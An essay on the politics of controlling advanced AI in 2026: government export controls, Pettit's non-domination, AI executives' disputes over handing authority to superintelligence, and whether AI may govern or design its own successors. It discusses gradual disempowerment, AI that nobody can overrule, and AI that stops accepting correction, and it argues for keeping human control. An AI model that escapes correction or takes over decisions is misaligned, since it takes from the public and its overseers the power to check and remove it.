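Containing AI requires someone to decide which models can spread, and in 2026 the US government took on that role. According to an October article in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the government could now stop a model from spreading, but had no clear answer about who should make that decision or what evidence should justify it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* criticized officials for making such decisions without clear rules, and added that Trump's supporters would not like a Democrat to have this much discretion.

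Pettit's theory of freedom explains what is wrong with such discretion even if officials use it well. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, so the slave can do as he likes, but only while the master's good mood lasts, which gives the slave every reason to flatter him. Pettit calls the slave unfree because the master could interfere whenever he chose without having to answer for it, whereas the slave would count as free if freedom were just the absence of interference. Freedom as *non-domination* requires that nobody hold such unchecked power over anyone else.

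Under Pettit's theory, a company that holds the most capable model and does only good with it is still a kind master, and so is a president who blocks only dangerous models. But publishing the weights could give many people a smaller power of the same kind, such as a neighbour who can get into anyone's bank account. The theory applies to both private and public power, so it doesn't in itself favour either spreading or containing AI.

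It does favour checks on whoever holds power. A government could publish its criteria for blocking a model in advance, give reasons for each decision, and let an independent body reverse it. Amodei's June proposal includes part of this, since it would let the government block or reverse a release if outside assessors found unacceptable risks. A decision based on an assessor's findings is easier to contest than one based on an official's opinion. People outside AI companies would also need a way to contest the decision, since it affects them too.

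### The dispute of November 2026

By the autumn, the argument had shifted from who should control AI to whether people should keep control at all. *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, gives its author's own views, not the company's. The "consensus" is an expectation, common in the AI industry but seldom said aloud, that humans will stop running the world. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, used the same phrase when he told Axios that this view is extremely common in AI safety circles, where some people welcome it and others don't.

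In early November, Sam Altman wrote on X that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should limit progress in AI, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes him as saying that same month that curing cancer is "a terrible sales pitch" if it means people lose "all agency and control and voice in the future".

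Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, opposed a "handover" of society to AI and called for technology that gives all humans more agency in a 22 November post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He also called it lazy to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that companies need only make it safe.

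On 25 November, Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view it described as common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, unnamed sources told Axios that some employees close to Amodei think people will and should safely hand authority to AI instead of fighting to keep it. Axios also mentioned an old company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes the slide, where co-founder Jared Kaplan asks what Anthropic's vision for a better world is and puts the phrase in parentheses, possibly as a joke. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei has always supported human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

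Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reprinted in full. He said it was absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and called handing government over to AI "a terrible idea". Supporters of autocracy, he wrote, have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination even if it is true. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

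He distinguished this from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, about which he had mixed views. He thought automation could save many lives, but he might slow or stop it where it would destroy jobs too quickly, and he thought people may prefer to do some things themselves. He saw no real difference between AI companies on this point, and accused some chief executives of repeating slogans like "human control and agency" without changing their products.

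### Did the rivals only change their slogans?

Amodei's accusation is at least partly fair, since OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all sell systems that do more and more work by themselves. Their assistants treat users differently, but not in the way the slogans suggest. When Sturgeon and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's were much better than OpenAI's at leaving important decisions to the user, but the worst at accepting users' unusual values.

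His rivals can point to other steps they have taken. Wang says that Meta delayed its Muse model for months on safety grounds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. In it, OpenAI also says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. These steps are more than slogans because they affect how fast and how far AI develops, but they don't change what an assistant does when somebody asks it to make a decision for them.

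OpenAI would measure capability using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. A lower number is better, but it doesn't show how much smarter than a person the model is. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI hasn't specified who may relax the limits beyond "society", which is not an institution that can hold a vote or overrule a company.

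Two of Amodei's earlier remarks also caused him trouble. In a February 2026 interview with *The New York Times*, he spoke of wanting to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Late in 2024, he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order humans around. *The Straits Times* notes that his reply addressed neither remark. The first seems compatible with his reply, because it concerns particular cases and he still supports automating some tasks that could save lives. The second is harder to reconcile, because giving people orders goes beyond automating a task, though he was making a prediction and may not have wanted it to come true.

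### Where tasks end and government begins

*The Silent Consensus* describes a case that falls between clear examples of tasks, such as developing cancer drugs, and clear examples of government, such as the work of parliaments. In this case, competition pushes owners to let AI systems run their companies, until humans have lost their leading role in the economy without anyone having voted to give it up. Each step automates a task, and together the steps amount to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

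A promise never to hand government to AI offers limited protection. Altman has said that preventing a handover means accounting for competition and for accidental as well as intentional transfers of control, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Amodei wants to leave some decisions about automation to governments and others to companies or consumers. That is sensible for most products, but consumers who choose the cheaper product aren't deciding whether people should run the economy.

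The type of work matters less than whether people can take the decision back, as when one person delegates to an assistant. Many democracies let unelected central bankers set interest rates, but the legislature usually sets the bank's goals, can question its governor, and can change the law if it dislikes the results. An AI system that set interest rates on those terms would be doing a task, but it would be governing if it also chose its own goals or if nobody could remove it.

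### Better decisions or legitimate ones?

Amodei's argument has a factual part and a moral part. The factual part is his doubt that autocrats make better decisions. This has always been a strong objection to rule by kings and dictators, but it may be a weak objection to rule by AI systems, which already outperform people at many things. If it is weak, the argument depends entirely on the moral part.

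Philosophers who judge political systems by their outcomes, such as Richard Arneson, would not accept the moral part. On their view, democracy is valuable because it usually produces better results than the alternatives, and people should replace it if something else reliably does better. If government by AI would prevent 50,000 deaths a year, keeping human government on principle would mean letting those people die, which would be hard to justify to them.

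Skill at running a society doesn't settle what its goals should be. In the *Republic*, Plato compares democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them can navigate. Obsolete considers a modern version, in which letting people run the world would feel like letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship. But passengers on a cruise have already agreed where they are going, while citizens disagree about the destination.

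In his 2008 book *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund also denies that expertise gives anyone the right to rule. A neighbour who is a doctor may be right about what you should eat, but she can't lock your fridge without some further justification that people could reasonably accept. Estlund's argument leaves open the possibility that an AI system with a perfect record might one day have such a justification. Pettit's objection would apply even then, because however good the system's record, its subjects would be living under a kind master unless they could check and remove it.

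The comparison with autocracy is imperfect. Autocracy puts one person above his equals, which is part of what makes it insulting. Obeying an AI system may insult nobody if it is just a machine, since few people feel insulted by a traffic light. But an elected council can move a traffic light, and residents can vote out the council. They would have no such control over a governing AI system that nobody could overrule, and if its developer could overrule it, the developer would be the autocrat.

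"Never" is also too strong. Britain was due to hold a general election by 1940, but Parliament postponed it until 1945 because of the war. The delay gave up some self-determination for security, and most people think it was justified. Parliament had to renew the postponement every year, so it kept the power to end it. A more defensible rule is that people may hand over decisions to get better results, as long as they keep a real ability to take them back.

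This also limits what voters may do. If 60% voted to put an AI system permanently in charge, the decision would bind the other 40% and everybody born afterwards. Voters can normally undo what earlier voters did, but a permanent handover would deprive later voters of the power to decide who is in charge, which the majority had just used.

### Did anyone vote to build it?

Obsolete's main complaint is that democratic governance should begin with the decision whether to build machines that could replace people, but the companies made that decision themselves and then asked the public for suggestions. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports a 2023 poll of 1,118 Americans in which 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. A poll isn't legally binding, and democracies let companies build most products without a vote, but most manufacturers don't say that their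 product might end human influence over the future.

Amodei told CBS that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" of AI by democratic governments, which he expected to take years to arrange. He has also written that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, so it could arrive before such an arrangement. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticizes his policy proposals as also too slow for that timeline, because he wanted to begin with transparency laws and add binding rules later.

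Obsolete also cites a February interview in which Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day help write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. He said he wouldn't do it yet because legislatures are so slow. That is an argument from efficiency, which he says should never outweigh legitimacy. He could reply that writing rules for a company's product isn't governing a country, but that reply becomes weaker as more people rely on the product. The complaint applies equally to Altman and Wang, whose companies are trying to build the same technology.

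### Driving, medicine, courts and AI research

Self-determination gives people little reason to keep driving themselves. Nearly everyone in a car wants to arrive without hitting anybody, so the choice between a human and a computer driver should depend on which is safer. But self-determination does matter when deciding whether the law should ban human drivers. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year and driverless cars would kill 100. AI could help estimate those numbers, but a legislature should weigh the 900 lives a ban would save against an activity that many people enjoy and some need. The legislature could also repeal the ban later if it proved to be a mistake.

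In medicine, the main protection is personal autonomy. A competent adult may refuse an operation even when the surgeon is right that she needs it, and the same should hold when the surgeon is a robot. She has no comparable interest in having a human read her scan if software reads it better. But some medical decisions are collective. Suppose an AI system correctly predicts that a kidney would give one patient 20 more years of life and another patient 10, but the second has waited six years longer. No prediction can determine how much waiting should count, so people should make that rule and the system can apply it.

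Courts are closer to government, because a judge decides what the state may do to someone by force. An AI system might still be more accurate. If three in every thousand convictions by human judges were wrong, and only one in every thousand by AI judges, two more innocent people would lose their freedom for every thousand convictions under human judges, and many defendants would prefer the AI. A country could let defendants choose an AI judge and still appeal to a human one. But judges also develop the law when they decide new kinds of cases, and those decisions bind people who were never in court. Such decisions should stay with people whom other institutions can hold to account. A human participation threshold like the one RAND proposes would be one way to guarantee this.

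Automating AI research, unlike automating an ordinary technical task, could affect what people are able to control afterwards. Companies should count that effect among the results, and not automate the research as soon as AI does it better. If AI systems design their successors and nobody understands the designs, people may lose the ability to check anything else they have handed over. Amodei agrees that full automation would be dangerous, and wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "without meaningful human supervision or understanding".

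He didn't say how much supervision is enough. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market launch that Claude made more than 90% of September's contributions to its codebase. People may still be directing that work by deciding what to build. But a company that decides alone how much supervision is enough is deciding for everyone, including people who would have supported Aguirre's hard caps on computing power. The argument from self-determination therefore applies more strongly to AI research than to driving or diagnosis, even though research teams have never been elected. People who regret letting AI systems build their own successors can reverse that decision only if the successors still accept correction, whereas a country that regrets banning human drivers can repeal the ban.
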